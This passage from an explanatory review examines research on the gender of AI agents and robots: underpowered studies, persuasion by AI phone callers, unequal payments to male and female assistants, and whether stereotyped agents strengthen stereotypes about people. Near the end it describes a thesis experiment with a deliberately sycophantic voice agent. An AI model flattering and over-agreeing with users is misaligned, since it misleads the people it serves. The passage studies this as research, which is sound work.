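Some of these conflicts need no psychological explanation, because most of the experiments were too small to give stable answers. Suppose that researchers compare two groups of 20 people, one with a male agent and one with a female agent. Measured in standard deviations, the uncertainty in the difference (its standard error) is the square root of 2/20, or about 0.32. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the .05 level, the true difference must be about 2.8 times as large as this. (The 2.8 is 1.96 for the significance test plus 0.84 for the 80% chance.)

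**Smallest difference found reliably = 2.8 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.9 standard deviations**

The gap between Baxter and colleagues' male and female mechanic bots was large, at about 0.7 standard deviations. But there were only 20 people per bot, and the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to nearly one point on the five-point scale.

A match effect is harder to detect, because it combines four averages and each adds its own uncertainty. With *n* people in each of the four versions, the standard error is √(4/*n*). The number needed to find a match effect of 0.4 standard deviations is therefore:

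**n = 4 × (2.8 ÷ 0.4)² = 4 × 49 = 196 people per version, or 784 in all**

Detecting a simple difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups would take only 98 people in each, or 196 in all. An effect of 0.4 is also reasonable to plan for, since it means each agent gains an average of 0.2 standard deviations from being in the matching role. The same formula gives the smallest interaction that each four-group experiment could reliably detect.

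| Experiment | People per version | Smallest interaction found reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Kuchenbrandt and colleagues | about 18 | 1.3 standard deviations |
| Neuteboom and de Graaf | about 22 | 1.2 |
| Tay and colleagues (2014) | about 41 | 0.9 |
| Forgas-Coll and Huertas-Garcia (gender and personality) | about 55 | 0.8 |

These figures are approximate, and studies in which each person rates several agents or tasks can use fewer people. But Kuchenbrandt and colleagues made a similar calculation, estimating that they would have needed 130 people to detect medium effects and 780 to detect small ones. They called such numbers "impractical and almost unattainable" for robot experiments.

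If the true match effect is 0.4 standard deviations and many teams test it with 20 people per version, only about one experiment in seven would show a significant effect. Nearly one in five would show a difference in the wrong direction, though rarely a significant one. The smallest significant result is about 0.9 standard deviations, so any experiment that reached significance in the expected direction would estimate the effect at more than twice its true size.

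Small experiments would therefore produce similarly mixed results even if every user population had the same modest preference. Most teams would report no preference, a few would report a strong one, and an occasional team would report the reverse. The null results from Kuchenbrandt and colleagues and from Neuteboom and de Graaf are weak evidence that no preference exists, and small studies that found large effects probably overestimate them. The same pattern could arise if there were no match effect and researchers mainly published positive results that occurred by chance, so designers can't tell from the disagreement alone which explanation is true.

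The AI manager experiments show that chatbot studies can now recruit samples of this size. Teams that need people to meet a physical robot one at a time still struggle to recruit that many, and would do better to repeat another laboratory's experiment exactly so that the results can be combined. Perugia and Lisy found that researchers in this field rarely do this.

### Whether participants saw the intended gender

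A sample can also be less able to detect an effect than its size suggests if some participants don't see the gender the researchers intended. If a quarter of them take the male robot for female and the female one for male, their reactions cancel out those of another quarter. The measured effect is then half its true size, and detecting it takes four times as many people.

Of the 35 papers in Perugia and Lisy's review, 13 had no manipulation check, and three asked about the robot's gender but didn't test the answers statistically. Even when a check finds a significant difference, people may not see the male robot as masculine. In a study by Ghazali and colleagues, the male and female robots differed significantly, but both seemed feminine, scoring 5.50 and 6.07 on a scale from 1 (masculine) to 7 (feminine). Alexander, the male robot in Neuteboom and de Graaf's pretest, also seemed feminine.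 Kuchenbrandt and colleagues' robots were much easier to tell apart, with Nera at 2.94 and Nero at 5.97 on a scale from female to male, so confusion about gender can't explain why the study found no match effect.

Researchers can instead analyse the gender that each participant perceived. Han, Cui and Yasseri did this because some people saw the "male" face as feminine and others saw the "female" face as masculine. Videira and DeAndrea's main result also concerns perceived gender. But researchers can assign a face or voice at random, not a perception. People who think most in stereotypes may be more likely both to see an assistant as very feminine and to mark it down on a masculine task. A poor performance on a feminine task might also make an assistant seem less feminine. It is therefore less certain that design causes the penalty for very feminine assistants than it would be if the penalty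 had followed assigned gender.

### Students, age and culture

About 60% of the papers in Perugia and Lisy's review relied on young adults, presumably mostly students. Kuchenbrandt and colleagues warn that older people may react differently because gender roles have changed within their lifetimes. Attitudes also vary within an age group. Bernotat and colleagues found that how much people stereotyped a robot depended partly on their benevolent sexism, the belief that women are delicate and need men's protection. A security company whose customers are mostly retired homeowners therefore can't assume they share the preferences of 25-year-old students. The customers' preference for stereotypical roles could be stronger or weaker.

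The date of an experiment may matter too. Parlangeli and colleagues cite a study by Charlesworth and Banaji of nearly 1.4 million tests taken between 2007 and 2018, in which people's stated stereotypes about science and careers weakened by 19% and 14% respectively. If preferences for stereotypical agents weakened too, experiments from the early 2010s would overstate how strong a preference designers should expect now. But Parlangeli and colleagues also cite research that found gender stereotypes largely stable between 1980 and 2014, and Videira and DeAndrea's result shows that the preference has not disappeared.

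None of these experiments was designed to compare countries. Tay and colleagues worked in Singapore, Kuchenbrandt and colleagues in Germany, and Parlangeli and colleagues in Italy, but they also used different robots and tasks, so culture is only one of many possible reasons their results differed. A study by Pitardi and colleagues, which Perugia and Lisy summarise, gives some reason to think culture matters. People felt more in control when a service robot shared their gender, and this effect was related to how strongly they held masculine cultural values.

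What people value in a job can also vary. Han, Cui and Yasseri cite research by Pavone and Desveaud (2025) on automated driving, where the usual preference can reverse because people associate women with caution and want a cautious driver. Parlangeli and colleagues list driving as a masculine job. A designer who chose a male voice for a self-driving car on that basis would overlook passengers' desire for caution.

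## Whether an agent's gender changes what users do

Most of the evidence for and against matching consists of ratings, but a hospital that buys a robot to advise patients needs to know whether patients will follow the advice. Someone can rate a male guard half a point higher than a female one and obey both equally quickly. Conversely, people who say an agent's gender is irrelevant may still treat male and female agents differently without noticing.

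Most experiments on users' behaviour, like many on their ratings, gave the agent only one job, so they tested the effect of its gender but not the effect of matching its gender to the job.

### What people say they would do

In *The Advisor Robot* (2006), Powers and Kiesler had a humanoid robot give people health advice, and varied the pitch of its voice and the proportions of its head. All the participants who met a childlike male robot said they would follow its advice, compared with half of those who met an adult female one.

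The two robots separated by 50 percentage points differed in apparent age as well as gender. Powers and Kiesler found that a male voice made the robot seem more knowledgeable and a short chin made it seem more sociable, and that both impressions made people more willing to take its advice. Some of the gap may therefore be due to the chin. Comparing the highest-scoring robot with a low-scoring one also exaggerates how much any single feature matters.

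Every robot in the experiment gave health advice, so the experiment tested the effects of the robot's gender and apparent age, but not the effect of matching them to its task. It is also unclear which gender would match, since people might compare a health adviser to a doctor or a nurse. Participants only had to say that they would follow the advice, not act on it.

Stated intentions can also depend on how the last encounter went. In Han and colleagues' experiment, which used written descriptions of AI managers, people were more willing to work with a manager that had just given them the bonus. The bonus explained about 7.5% of the variation in willingness that other factors left unexplained, a larger share than for any of the other five ratings. The manager's gender had no significant effect on willingness. All the managers did the same job, so this was another test of gender alone.

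### Donations and advice

In *Persuasive Robotics*, Siegel, Breazeal and Norton (2009) tested whether a robot's gender affected donations. Visitors to the Museum of Science in Boston met a humanoid robot presented as either male or female. After a short conversation and a persuasive appeal, the robot asked for a donation. Men were more likely to give money to the female robot, while women showed little preference.

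The visitors also filled in a questionnaire, in which both men and women tended to rate the robot of the opposite sex as more credible, trustworthy and engaging. Men's donations were consistent with their ratings, but women showed little preference for the male robot when they donated, so a designer who had only the questionnaires would have mispredicted women's behaviour.

This experiment also tested gender alone. Asking for charity may be a feminine role, because people associate women with care for others, and that might explain the female robot's success with men. But if role fit were the only reason, women should have favoured the female robot too, unless they hold the stereotype less strongly. The researchers would have needed a second, masculine request to test whether role fit mattered.

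Later experiments on robots and persuasion give the Boston result little support. In *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction*, Ghazali, Ham and colleagues (2018) had a robot advise people during a game and recorded their choices. The robot's gender did not affect trust. People felt more reactance, the irritation of being pushed, when the robot was of the opposite gender, whereas visitors in Boston had tended to rate the opposite-sex robot more favourably.

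Reactance strongly predicted how much participants said they trusted the robot, but not whether they behaved trustingly in the game. Irritation with an agent can therefore lower its ratings without making people ignore it.

*He Is Not More Persuasive Than Her* (Thellman et al., 2018) also found no gender bias towards robots giving speeches. Neither experiment repeated the donation request, so the Boston result could still hold for donations. But that result is a weak basis for giving a fundraising robot a woman's voice, especially if half the people it asks are women.

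### Persuasion by telephone

The largest of these experiments tested whether an agent's voice changes how persuasive it is. Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and colleagues there and at Purdue had AI callers phone about 4,300 American adults to discuss government spending (*PNAS*, 2026).

The experiment addressed an old problem in research on human speakers, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more persuasive*. Men and women may differ in how they argue as well as in how they sound, so if a woman persuades listeners less, researchers can't easily tell whether her voice or her phrasing is the reason. Even trained actors struggle to remove gendered habits from a live conversation. With an AI caller, researchers can change the voice and keep the instructions the same.

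Busby and colleagues recruited participants through the survey company Verasight in May and June 2025. Participants first answered three questions about defence spending and three about aid to the poor, such as whether the spending does more harm than good and whether the government should increase it. The researchers combined each set of three answers into one attitude score. To balance the conditions, they grouped participants by gender and party, then assigned half to discuss defence and half to discuss aid.

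Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), an account in a Russian online newspaper, says the calls lasted two or three minutes and used 14 synthetic voices, male and female, with various accents. Software turned the participant's speech into text, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a reply, and a synthetic voice read it out. The caller asked what the participant thought and then gave several arguments for the opposite view. Participants knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, although the caller did not say so.

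After the calls, people's answers had moved, on average, towards the position the caller argued for. The shift was larger for defence than for aid, and larger among women than men. Whether the voice was male or female made no statistically significant difference.

The caller's voice was chosen at random, so the result for voices is a fair test of the voice's effect. The difference between men and women is only an association because researchers can't assign participants a gender.

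Using 14 voices is a strength because differences unrelated to gender, such as how clear or natural a voice sounds, tend to average out across several voices of each gender. An experiment with only one male and one female voice can't separate the effect of gender from the effects of those differences.

### Two accounts of the same experiment

Unlike the donation study, the telephone experiment could test the effect of matching the voice's gender to a stereotype, as well as the effect of gender itself. The voice could match the topic, since defence is stereotypically masculine and aid to the poor is stereotypically feminine. It could also match the position taken on either topic, which can be stereotypically masculine or feminine too. For example, a woman's voice that argues for cutting the defence budget matches the position but not the topic.

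| The caller argues for | Stereotype of the topic | Likely stereotype of the position |
|---|---|---|
| More defence spending | Masculine | Masculine |
| Less defence spending | Masculine | Feminine |
| More aid to the poor | Feminine | Feminine |
| Less aid to the poor | Feminine | Masculine |

An early summary of the work gave a more troubling result than the published one. *The Sound of Persuasion*, on the website of Brigham Young's Social Science and AI Lab, reported "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, and no such penalty for male voices. The same abstract appears under Preece's name in a conference paper, *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI*, and presents the penalty as support for role congruity theory.

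The two accounts agree on the overall result, since the abstract also says that the gender of the voice had no aggregate effect. They differ on the penalty, which the early abstract presented as a main finding and the published work presented as a possibility for other researchers to test. According to Век, the penalty was small, appeared only in some situations and came from an exploratory analysis of separate groups.

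That more cautious reading is probably the better one. If voices made no difference, comparing male and female callers for each of the four positions would still produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴, if the comparisons are independent). Dividing the participants by gender or party as well would raise that figure.

The caller argued against whatever the participant believed, so a caller that defended military spending spoke only to people who were sceptical of it. Comparing male and female voices within that group is still fair. But if the female voices did worse than the male ones there and not among supporters of military spending, the cause could be differences between the people in the two groups rather than the caller's position.

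Still, the penalty isn't implausible, because it is one-sided in the same way as the loss of credibility for very feminine assistants on masculine tasks. The evidence would be much stronger if the penalty appeared again in a second experiment designed to test for it.

The size of the sample limits how large the effects could be. With about 2,150 people per voice gender, the smallest overall difference that the experiment could reliably detect is:

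**2.8 × √(2/2,150) ≈ 0.09 standard deviations**

For a match effect, with the participants divided evenly into four groups of about 1,075, it is:

**2.8 × √(4/1,075) ≈ 0.17 standard deviations**

Measuring attitudes before the call probably made the experiment more sensitive than this. Even a general advantage for male voices of a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to matter much to most designers, would therefore probably have shown up. A match effect of 0.4 standard deviations, a reasonable size to plan for in studies of ratings, should have been easy to find.

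The result is also a reason to be cautious about stated preferences. Dolan cites two experiments from 2015 in which voters tended to prefer candidates with lower-pitched voices, which they associated with strength and competence. A campaign manager who relied on those experiments might have given every AI caller a deep male voice without making the calls more persuasive.

The experiment measured the attitudes participants reported, not actions such as voting or giving money. It is still better evidence about conduct than a rating of the caller would be. Participants answered the same questions about spending a second time and did not have to judge whether a woman sounded authoritative about defence, so anyone who wanted to seem unprejudiced had no obvious way to do so.

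The choice of voice may still matter. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, a field experiment with persuasive voice chatbots, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should match a voice's features to the social context in which the agent talks to users, rather than look for one voice that people generally prefer. A voice has many features besides gender, so a company could follow this advice without giving men's voices to its technical agents and women's to its caring ones.

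### Splitting money with an assistant

An experiment that appeared in October 2026 did find that an agent's gender affected what people did. Hausfeld and colleagues had 189 knowledge workers brainstorm workplace problems with AI assistants in virtual reality. Johan wore jeans and a T-shirt and had a male voice, while Johanna wore a skirt and had a female voice. Both ran on the same OpenAI language model (Kitson, 2026, *Identical AI assistants, unequal pay*).

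After a task, participants divided up to four Swiss francs of real money between themselves and the assistant. *Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d'argent en moins* (Loupia, 2026) reports how many people worked with each version of the assistant. The last two rows below assume a full pot of four francs.

| | Johan | Johanna |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 93 | 96 |
| Average payment to the assistant | 2.96 francs | 2.54 francs |
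| Assistant's share of the pot | 74% | 63.5% |
| Left for the participant | 1.04 francs | 1.46 francs |

Press reports put the gap at 10.25%, which is a share of the four-franc pot. The two averages differ by 42 centimes, or 10.5% of the pot, but 10.25% would be 41 centimes, and rounding in the averages could explain the one-centime difference. As a share of what Johan received, the gap is about 14%.

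The headline of Loupia's article, that the female AI received 10% less money, therefore understates the difference as most people would read it. Kitson mentions Ireland's gender pay gap, which was 9.6% in 2022. Statisticians normally express such gaps as a percentage of men's pay, so the comparable figure for the AI agents is 14%.

Even so, "pay" doesn't quite describe this money, because the researchers told participants it would fund the AI's development. People gave both assistants well over half the pot, which they might not have done if they had thought of the money as their own wages. Someone who gave Johanna less may have been judging how much her development deserved support rather than how much her work was worth.

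Of the 34 participants the researchers interviewed afterwards, 30 said they would trust and reward a male and a female assistant equally. But both male and female participants had given Johanna less. The researchers call this a "metacognitive blind spot", meaning that people believe in a fair principle and don't notice when they break it.

The interviews don't quite prove that users misjudge how an agent's gender affects them. Each participant worked with assistants of one gender, so nobody chose to pay Johan more than Johanna, and the gap exists only as a difference between two groups' averages. The 30 interviewees could have been right about themselves if other participants produced the gap. Still, it is hard to see how designers could have learned of the difference by asking users about it.

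Participants might have paid Johanna less because she was female or because she looked less human, and the researchers say that they can't tell which. Participants rated her as less humanlike than Johan. The experiment also compared text-based, robotic and humanlike assistants, and one interviewee insisted that appearance shouldn't affect rewards, then realised that they had paid the more humanlike assistant more.

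The researchers suspect that the two explanations are connected. A pilot study had found the two avatars about equally humanlike, and other research suggests that people sometimes see women as less than fully human. If Johanna's gender made her seem less human and this reduced her pay, her gender would still be the cause.

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it*, note that people have generally found female bots more humanlike than male ones. If that is the usual pattern, something particular to Johanna may have made her seem less human in the main experiment, such as how her voice sounded over a headset during a long conversation. The researchers can't rule this out because they used only one avatar of each gender. Using several of each, as Busby and colleagues did with voices, would rule it out far more convincingly than a pilot study.

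Because the study included only brainstorming, it tested the effect of the agent's gender but not the effect of matching gender to role. Many office jobs are stereotypically feminine, and Johanna might have lost as much or more in a caring role, so the result doesn't show a penalty specific to women in office jobs.

### Exploitation and distrust

Bazazi and colleagues had 402 participants play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. They labelled each participant's partner as human or AI and as male or female. Playing this game is closer to dealing with a partner than with an assistant.

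| Your choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | You get 3, partner gets 3 | You get 0, partner gets 5 |
| Defect | You get 5, partner gets 0 | You get 1, partner gets 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, yet both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who expects the partner to cooperate may defect to take the five points (exploitation), while one who expects the partner to defect may defect to avoid ending up with nothing (distrust). The choice is the same either way, so researchers can tell the motives apart only if they also know what the player expected.

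In a study reported in Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* (2025), participants tended to exploit AI partners labelled female and distrust those labelled male, about as much as they did human partners with the same labels. But they exploited female-labelled AI more than female-labelled humans.

These results fit the stereotype of women as warm and considerate. If people expect a female partner to cooperate, they have more to gain by defecting, and they have less reason to feel guilty when the partner is a machine. They expect an agent labelled male to be a harder opponent. So believing that an agent is kind can lead people to treat it worse.

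The game tested gender alone, since the partners had no job and only a label indicated their gender. The result is therefore harder to attribute to a badly drawn face or an odd voice, as one might with Johanna. But most uses of an agent are unlike playing for points with a stranger. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can't exploit it in the same sense, because the chatbot has nothing to lose.

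The result matters more for agents that act on someone else's behalf. A company might give a woman's name to an agent that negotiates refunds because customers find the name pleasant. If customers expect the agent to give way, they may press harder or make claims they wouldn't try on a male agent. A male name could cause a different problem, since customers who expect a tough opponent may refuse a reasonable offer. Satisfaction surveys would probably miss both problems. A count of failed negotiations might miss them too, because it wouldn't distinguish failures caused by exploitation from those caused by distrust.

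### Why the results point in different directions

Men gave more to a female robot in Boston, but both men and women gave less to a female assistant in the office experiment. Over the telephone, the gender of the voice made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple preference for agents of one gender.

These results make more sense if an agent's gender affects only particular kinds of decision. The Boston robot asked for help, whereas Johan and Johanna had done work that people could reward. A man might be generous to a female robot that appeals to him and still think less of a female assistant's ideas. The telephone callers asked for neither money nor credit, and participants had arguments to consider, which may have made the voice less influential. This explanation is speculative, and the experiments differed in many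 other ways, including the country, the agent and the date, with 17 years between the first and the last.

By the same calculation as for the telephone calls, the office experiment's sample was large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between the two groups. Its estimate of the pay gap is therefore much less precise than the telephone result, and another laboratory repeating the experiment could easily find a smaller or larger gap.

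This evidence doesn't settle whether matching an agent's gender to its role changes what users do. The telephone experiment is the only large direct test, and any benefit of a match there was too small or too uncertain for the researchers to report as a main result. The better evidence that gender affects behaviour comes from the office and the cooperation game, but neither involved a match. Pupils' maths performance improved after they worked with a female engineering agent, but the comparison group had no agent, so designers can't treat the gains as evidence about matching.

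Researchers could easily turn the office experiment into a proper test of the match effect. They could give Johan and Johanna two jobs, such as diagnosing a fault in a computer network and helping a manager comfort a grieving colleague, and let people divide the money after each. If people gave Johanna less than Johan for the network job and more for the condolence job, that would show a match effect in how they divide their own money. To detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, the researchers would need roughly four times as many participants as the original experiment had, or fewer if each participant did both jobs.

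## Whether stereotyped agents strengthen stereotypes about people

People in the office experiment gave Johanna less money than Johan, but Johanna is software, and no woman lost anything. Designers have more to worry about if agents like her change how users see or treat women. Steeds, Claudy and colleagues (2025) call such a change stereotype spillover in *Do Voice Agents Affect People's Gender Stereotypes?*

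Evidence that people stereotype agents does not show that agents strengthen stereotypes about people. Pinelli, Sarda and Bry, for example, asked people what they expected of chatbots with no gender. Participants expected a chatbot to be more masculine in stereotypically male situations and more feminine in stereotypically female ones, and the size of this difference depended on their hostile sexism (antagonism towards women). They already held these expectations, and using the chatbots might not have changed their views of real men and women.

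### The argument for harm

The best-known statement of the argument is UNESCO's 2019 report *I'd Blush if I Could*. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) recounts that the report's title was Siri's reply when a user called it a bitch. The report criticised such replies and also argued that female-voiced assistants present women as obliging helpers. It drew on the psychologist Calvin Lai, who holds that people's gender associations depend on how often they encounter them. As assistants spread, people hear a woman's voice in a servant's role more often. They may then come to see real women as assistants, and think less of those who don't behave that way.

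The argument has three steps, and each needs its own evidence.

| Step | What has to happen | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Regular use of a female-voiced assistant strengthens the link between women and assisting | Users assigned different voices at random, with the link measured before and after |
| Transfer | Users apply the link to women as well as to machines | Measures of beliefs about real people, such as who would suit a secretarial job |
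| Conduct | Users treat women differently | Observed behaviour, such as whom a manager asks to take notes |

The argument can fail at any step. Many drivers have spent years taking directions from a female-voiced satnav, and they may have learned only that satnavs have female voices, not that women are good navigators. The kind of task may also matter. ADAPT Centre's *The Human-Computer Interaction@UCD Seminar*, the notice for a talk by Steeds, describes the risk as giving tasks that need little competence to a female-voiced assistant in the home, which calls to mind a stereotypical housewife. It adds that there was little data on whether using such assistants affects people's views.

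Even if every step works, the final effect could be tiny. Suppose that one standard deviation of extra exposure strengthens the association by 0.3 standard deviations, that the association affects beliefs about women at the same rate, and that those beliefs affect conduct at the same rate. If exposure changes conduct only through this chain, its effect on conduct is:

**0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 standard deviations**

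These figures are invented, but they show why a noticeable effect on associations doesn't imply a noticeable effect on conduct.

According to ISPR's *Can feminist robots challenge our biases?* (2022), companies have traditionally defended giving assistants a gender on the grounds that it is hard to make anything gender-neutral and that studies suggest users prefer a female voice. But if stereotyped assistants strengthen stereotypes about women, users' preferences can't show that the harm is acceptable, because much of it falls on women who never chose the product.

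In 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which is not legally binding. Under it, governments should keep gender stereotyping from carrying over into AI systems, and identify and correct it where it does. The recommendation treats a stereotype in a system as a problem in itself, so the request to correct it doesn't depend on proof that it strengthens stereotypes about people.

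### Direct tests of spillover

*Designed to Please* (Feuer, 2026), an undergraduate psychology thesis, tested whether stereotyped agents strengthen stereotypes, using the kind of agent that most worries people who believe they do. Participants (202 people) planned a trip with a voice agent that was either male or female, and either very sycophantic (eager to agree and please) or less so. Neither the agent's gender nor its sycophancy affected how far participants endorsed gender stereotypes, on explicit or implicit measures. Implicit measures infer an association indirectly, often from how quickly someone pairs words such as "woman" and "family".

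Participants did notice when the agent was sycophantic, but they rated the male agent as warmer than the female one. The female agent may therefore have been a poor example of the stereotype it was meant to reinforce.

The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. With about 101 people per gender, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more between the male and female agents.

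The worry about an agent that is both female and servile is about the interaction between gender and manner. With about 50 people per version, detecting that interaction would take an effect of roughly 0.8 standard deviations, which is a lot to expect from planning one trip. Feuer rightly concludes only that a single short interaction is unlikely to reinforce gender stereotypes, and leaves open whether long-term use might.

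A smaller test had a similar result. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant Helpfulness*, a student poster from the University of Texas at Tyler, Garza, Henley and Long had 62 people complete questionnaires about sexism and attitudes to women before and after hearing a recording of Siri answering imaginary trivia questions in a male or female voice. They had predicted that the female voice would increase benevolent sexism and traditional attitudes, but they report no significant difference between the voices in how either changed.

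But the poster's test statistic for attitudes to women, F = 6.338 with 57 degrees of freedom, would normally give a p-value of about .015, so either the number or the label "not significant" is probably wrong. The poster also doesn't give the direction of the difference, so the result isn't evidence for either side.

Every participant in that study had already used a voice assistant. Any short experiment with adults has this problem, because the argument is about years of exposure and the participants have already had some. Two more minutes of a female voice might not change their views any further, even if the previous five years had changed them.

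Agents that defy stereotypes provide better evidence that an agent can change stereotypes at all. Middle-school boys stereotyped engineering less after working with a female engineering agent. But that agent explicitly argued for engineering, unlike an assistant that sets kitchen timers. Children may respond more than adults because they have less experience of who does which job, but a study of one persuasive agent can't establish that.

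A convincing test would randomly assign households a female, male or ungendered voice and follow them for a year or more. It would include children who had never used an assistant, and would measure both what participants believed and how they treated people, for example how politely they spoke to male and female helpline staff.

Apple dropped Siri's female default in 2021, so researchers could make a rougher comparison between children whose families set up their first device just before the change and those whose families did so just after. This would work only if the change led many families to choose a different voice.

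### What research on people suggests

Research on role models gives some support to the idea that repeated examples shape stereotypes. Dasgupta and Asgari (2004), in *Seeing Is Believing*, followed female students through their first year at a women's college or a coeducational one. At the end of the year, those at the women's college showed less automatic stereotyping of women, and the number of female teachers they had met helped explain the difference. The students had chosen their colleges, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed.

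*Powerful Women* (Beaman et al., 2009) avoids that problem by studying Indian villages selected at random to have the post of council leader reserved for women. Men in those villages held weaker stereotypes about gender roles and no longer judged female leaders as less effective, but they still preferred male leaders. After two rounds of reservation, women were more likely to stand for and win unreserved seats.

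This is good evidence for all three steps in people, though it concerns breaking a stereotype rather than reinforcing one, and it applies only partly to agents. A council leader spends public money and settles matters that affect her neighbours, which gives them good reason to form an opinion of her, whereas most users have no such reason to think about who their assistant is supposed to be. But exposure to an assistant can also last for years, since a family may talk to it every day.

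The results from short interventions are much weaker. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures changed implicit measures, but often by less than 0.3 standard deviations. They generally changed behaviour only trivially, and the changes in implicit measures did not explain the changes in behaviour.

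This is a serious problem for the version of the argument in which an assistant creates an automatic association that then changes how people behave. Lai co-wrote the meta-analysis, and UNESCO had cited Lai's view of repeated exposure to support its argument. The two are compatible, because exposure could strengthen associations without much affecting what people do, but the later meta-analysis makes the step from association to behavior look less secure than UNESCO's report suggested.

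The meta-analysis doesn't rule out harm in other ways. Most of the studies used a single short session. Agents might also affect people's sense of what is normal, which people can state openly but an implicit test may not capture. A child who has only heard machines take orders in women's voices might think this is normal.

A 2016 study led by Lai tested how long such changes last. Nine interventions reduced implicit racial preferences immediately, but none had a detectable effect several hours to several days later. This suggests that one conversation with an agent won't have a lasting effect. But with daily use, the next conversation may come before the effect of the last one has faded.

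Agents may also reinforce stereotypes more easily than they weaken them. In *Social associations between voices and semantics affect word learning in voice-AI contexts*, Zellou, Rácz and Barreda (2026) found that people using what was presented as a language-learning app learned words less well when the gender of the voice clashed with the gender associated with the word. If the same is true of jobs, users will absorb the example of a female-voiced nurse more readily than that of a female-voiced mechanic. The experiment shows that existing associations affected what people learned, but not that hearing the voices changed those associations.

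### Insults and the sceptics' case

A more dramatic version of the argument for harm is that people who abuse a female-voiced assistant learn to abuse women. Many people shared this concern, and more than 150,000 signed a 2018 petition asking Apple and Amazon to make their assistants push back against sexual harassment. Lima and Morisseau consider the concern legitimate but doubt most of the assumptions behind it.

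Nobody outside the companies that make voice assistants knows how often users insult the assistants, because the companies don't publish the conversations. Researchers have mostly written the insults themselves and recorded the assistants' replies, or asked people to judge such exchanges. Users' motives are also unclear. Some are teasing the assistant or testing what it will say, and Amazon's store offers free add-ons that make Alexa insult its owner.

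Abusing a machine also does not necessarily make someone abusive towards people. Strait and colleagues (2018), as described by Lima and Morisseau, found that people who were abusive towards robots were also more abusive in their tweets. They attributed this to some people being more antisocial than others. If that explanation is right, the user's antisocial tendencies lead to both kinds of abuse, and insulting robots does not cause the abuse of people.

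Lima and Morisseau also compare the worry with the one about violent video games, whose effects on behaviour researchers have reassessed. This comparison gives the sceptics less support than it seems to, because the same article cites research in which sexist content in games influenced players' attitudes. Most players also do nothing in their daily lives that closely resembles shooting a soldier in a game, whereas most users of a voice assistant talk to women every day.

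Distinguishing between private and public use is more helpful. Someone who insults an assistant while alone isn't showing anyone what is acceptable, but if other people are listening, they may take the insult as a remark about women. Ford and colleagues (2013) found that men with strongly hostile attitudes to women were more likely to defend the existing positions of men and women after exposure to sexist jokes than after neutral ones. The men didn't need to believe the jokes were true. A father who insults a female-voiced speaker to entertain his family might have a similar effect on his sons, although the study didn't involve a machine.

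Sceptics can add that an assistant is one influence among many. A child hears from parents, teachers, friends and television, and sees which parent does the washing, so an assistant's voice may have very little effect. Lima and Morisseau also worry that focusing on an assistant's tone lets technology companies look progressive with little effort.

### Personas that users write

Companies chose the voices that UNESCO criticised, but users now write many personas themselves. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2025) studied 2.1 million English-language greetings from chatbots created by about a million users. These greetings are the opening messages that set the scene for a conversation with an invented character.

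Lee and Joseph extracted phrases such as "you are a new student" from the greetings and compared the words used for the user with those used for the other characters. The greetings tended to describe the user in less powerful and more feminine terms. "Alone" and "pregnant" were among the phrases most typical of the user, while other characters were more often described as rude, cold or bullies. Two graduate students who did not know the purpose of the study then judged 300 greetings each. The last column below is 100% minus the two published percentages.

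| Compared with the other characters, the user seems | More | Less | About the same or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 33.3% | 9.7% | 57.0% |
| Powerful | 16.8% | 42.8% | 40.4% |

These scenes reverse the arrangement that UNESCO criticised, in which the agent is an obliging woman and the user gives the orders. On Character.AI, the agent is often a domineering man, such as a mafia boss in an arranged marriage, and the user plays the woman who has to win him over. A rule against servile female assistants would not apply to these characters.

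The totals don't show how often a single greeting makes the user both feminine and weak. They also count every greeting equally, although 1.6% of the characters received over 80% of the conversations, so they might not reflect what users mostly encounter. One of the ten most popular characters, with 259 million chats, is "Alice the Bully", a girl who deliberately bumps into the user and calls them a dweeb.

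Lee and Joseph studied how people write the characters, but not how the characters affect the people who talk to them. The stories closely resemble romance fiction, which some critics have also accused of reinforcing gender roles and others have defended for challenging them. Some of the chatbots depart from conventional gender roles by letting users play a transgender character or swap gender by magic.

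Even so, sites like this would be a good place to look for spillover. The average user spent more than an hour a day on Character.AI in October 2024, far more exposure than any of the experiments provided, and by one estimate over half of users were 24 or younger. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the stories from users' existing tastes, since a teenager who already likes domineering heroes will choose more stories about them.

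Claudy and colleagues (2025), cited by Han and colleagues, found that letting people choose an AI's gender can prompt them to correct for stereotypes. Women in particular chose agents that didn't fit the stereotype in male-dominated fields.

### The precautionary reply

Supporters of caution can accept that the effect on any one user is probably small and still argue that it matters, because these products have an enormous number of users. In the invented chain of effects described earlier, one standard deviation of extra exposure shifts conduct by 0.027 standard deviations. If dismissiveness towards women follows a normal distribution, about 2.28% of people are more than two standard deviations above the average. Moving everyone up by 0.027 standard deviations raises the share above that threshold to about 2.43%. Among 100 million users, this means roughly 150,000 more very dismissive people.

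An experiment would have little chance of finding such a shift. By the usual formula, it would need:

**n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.027)² ≈ 21,500 people per group, or 43,000 in all**

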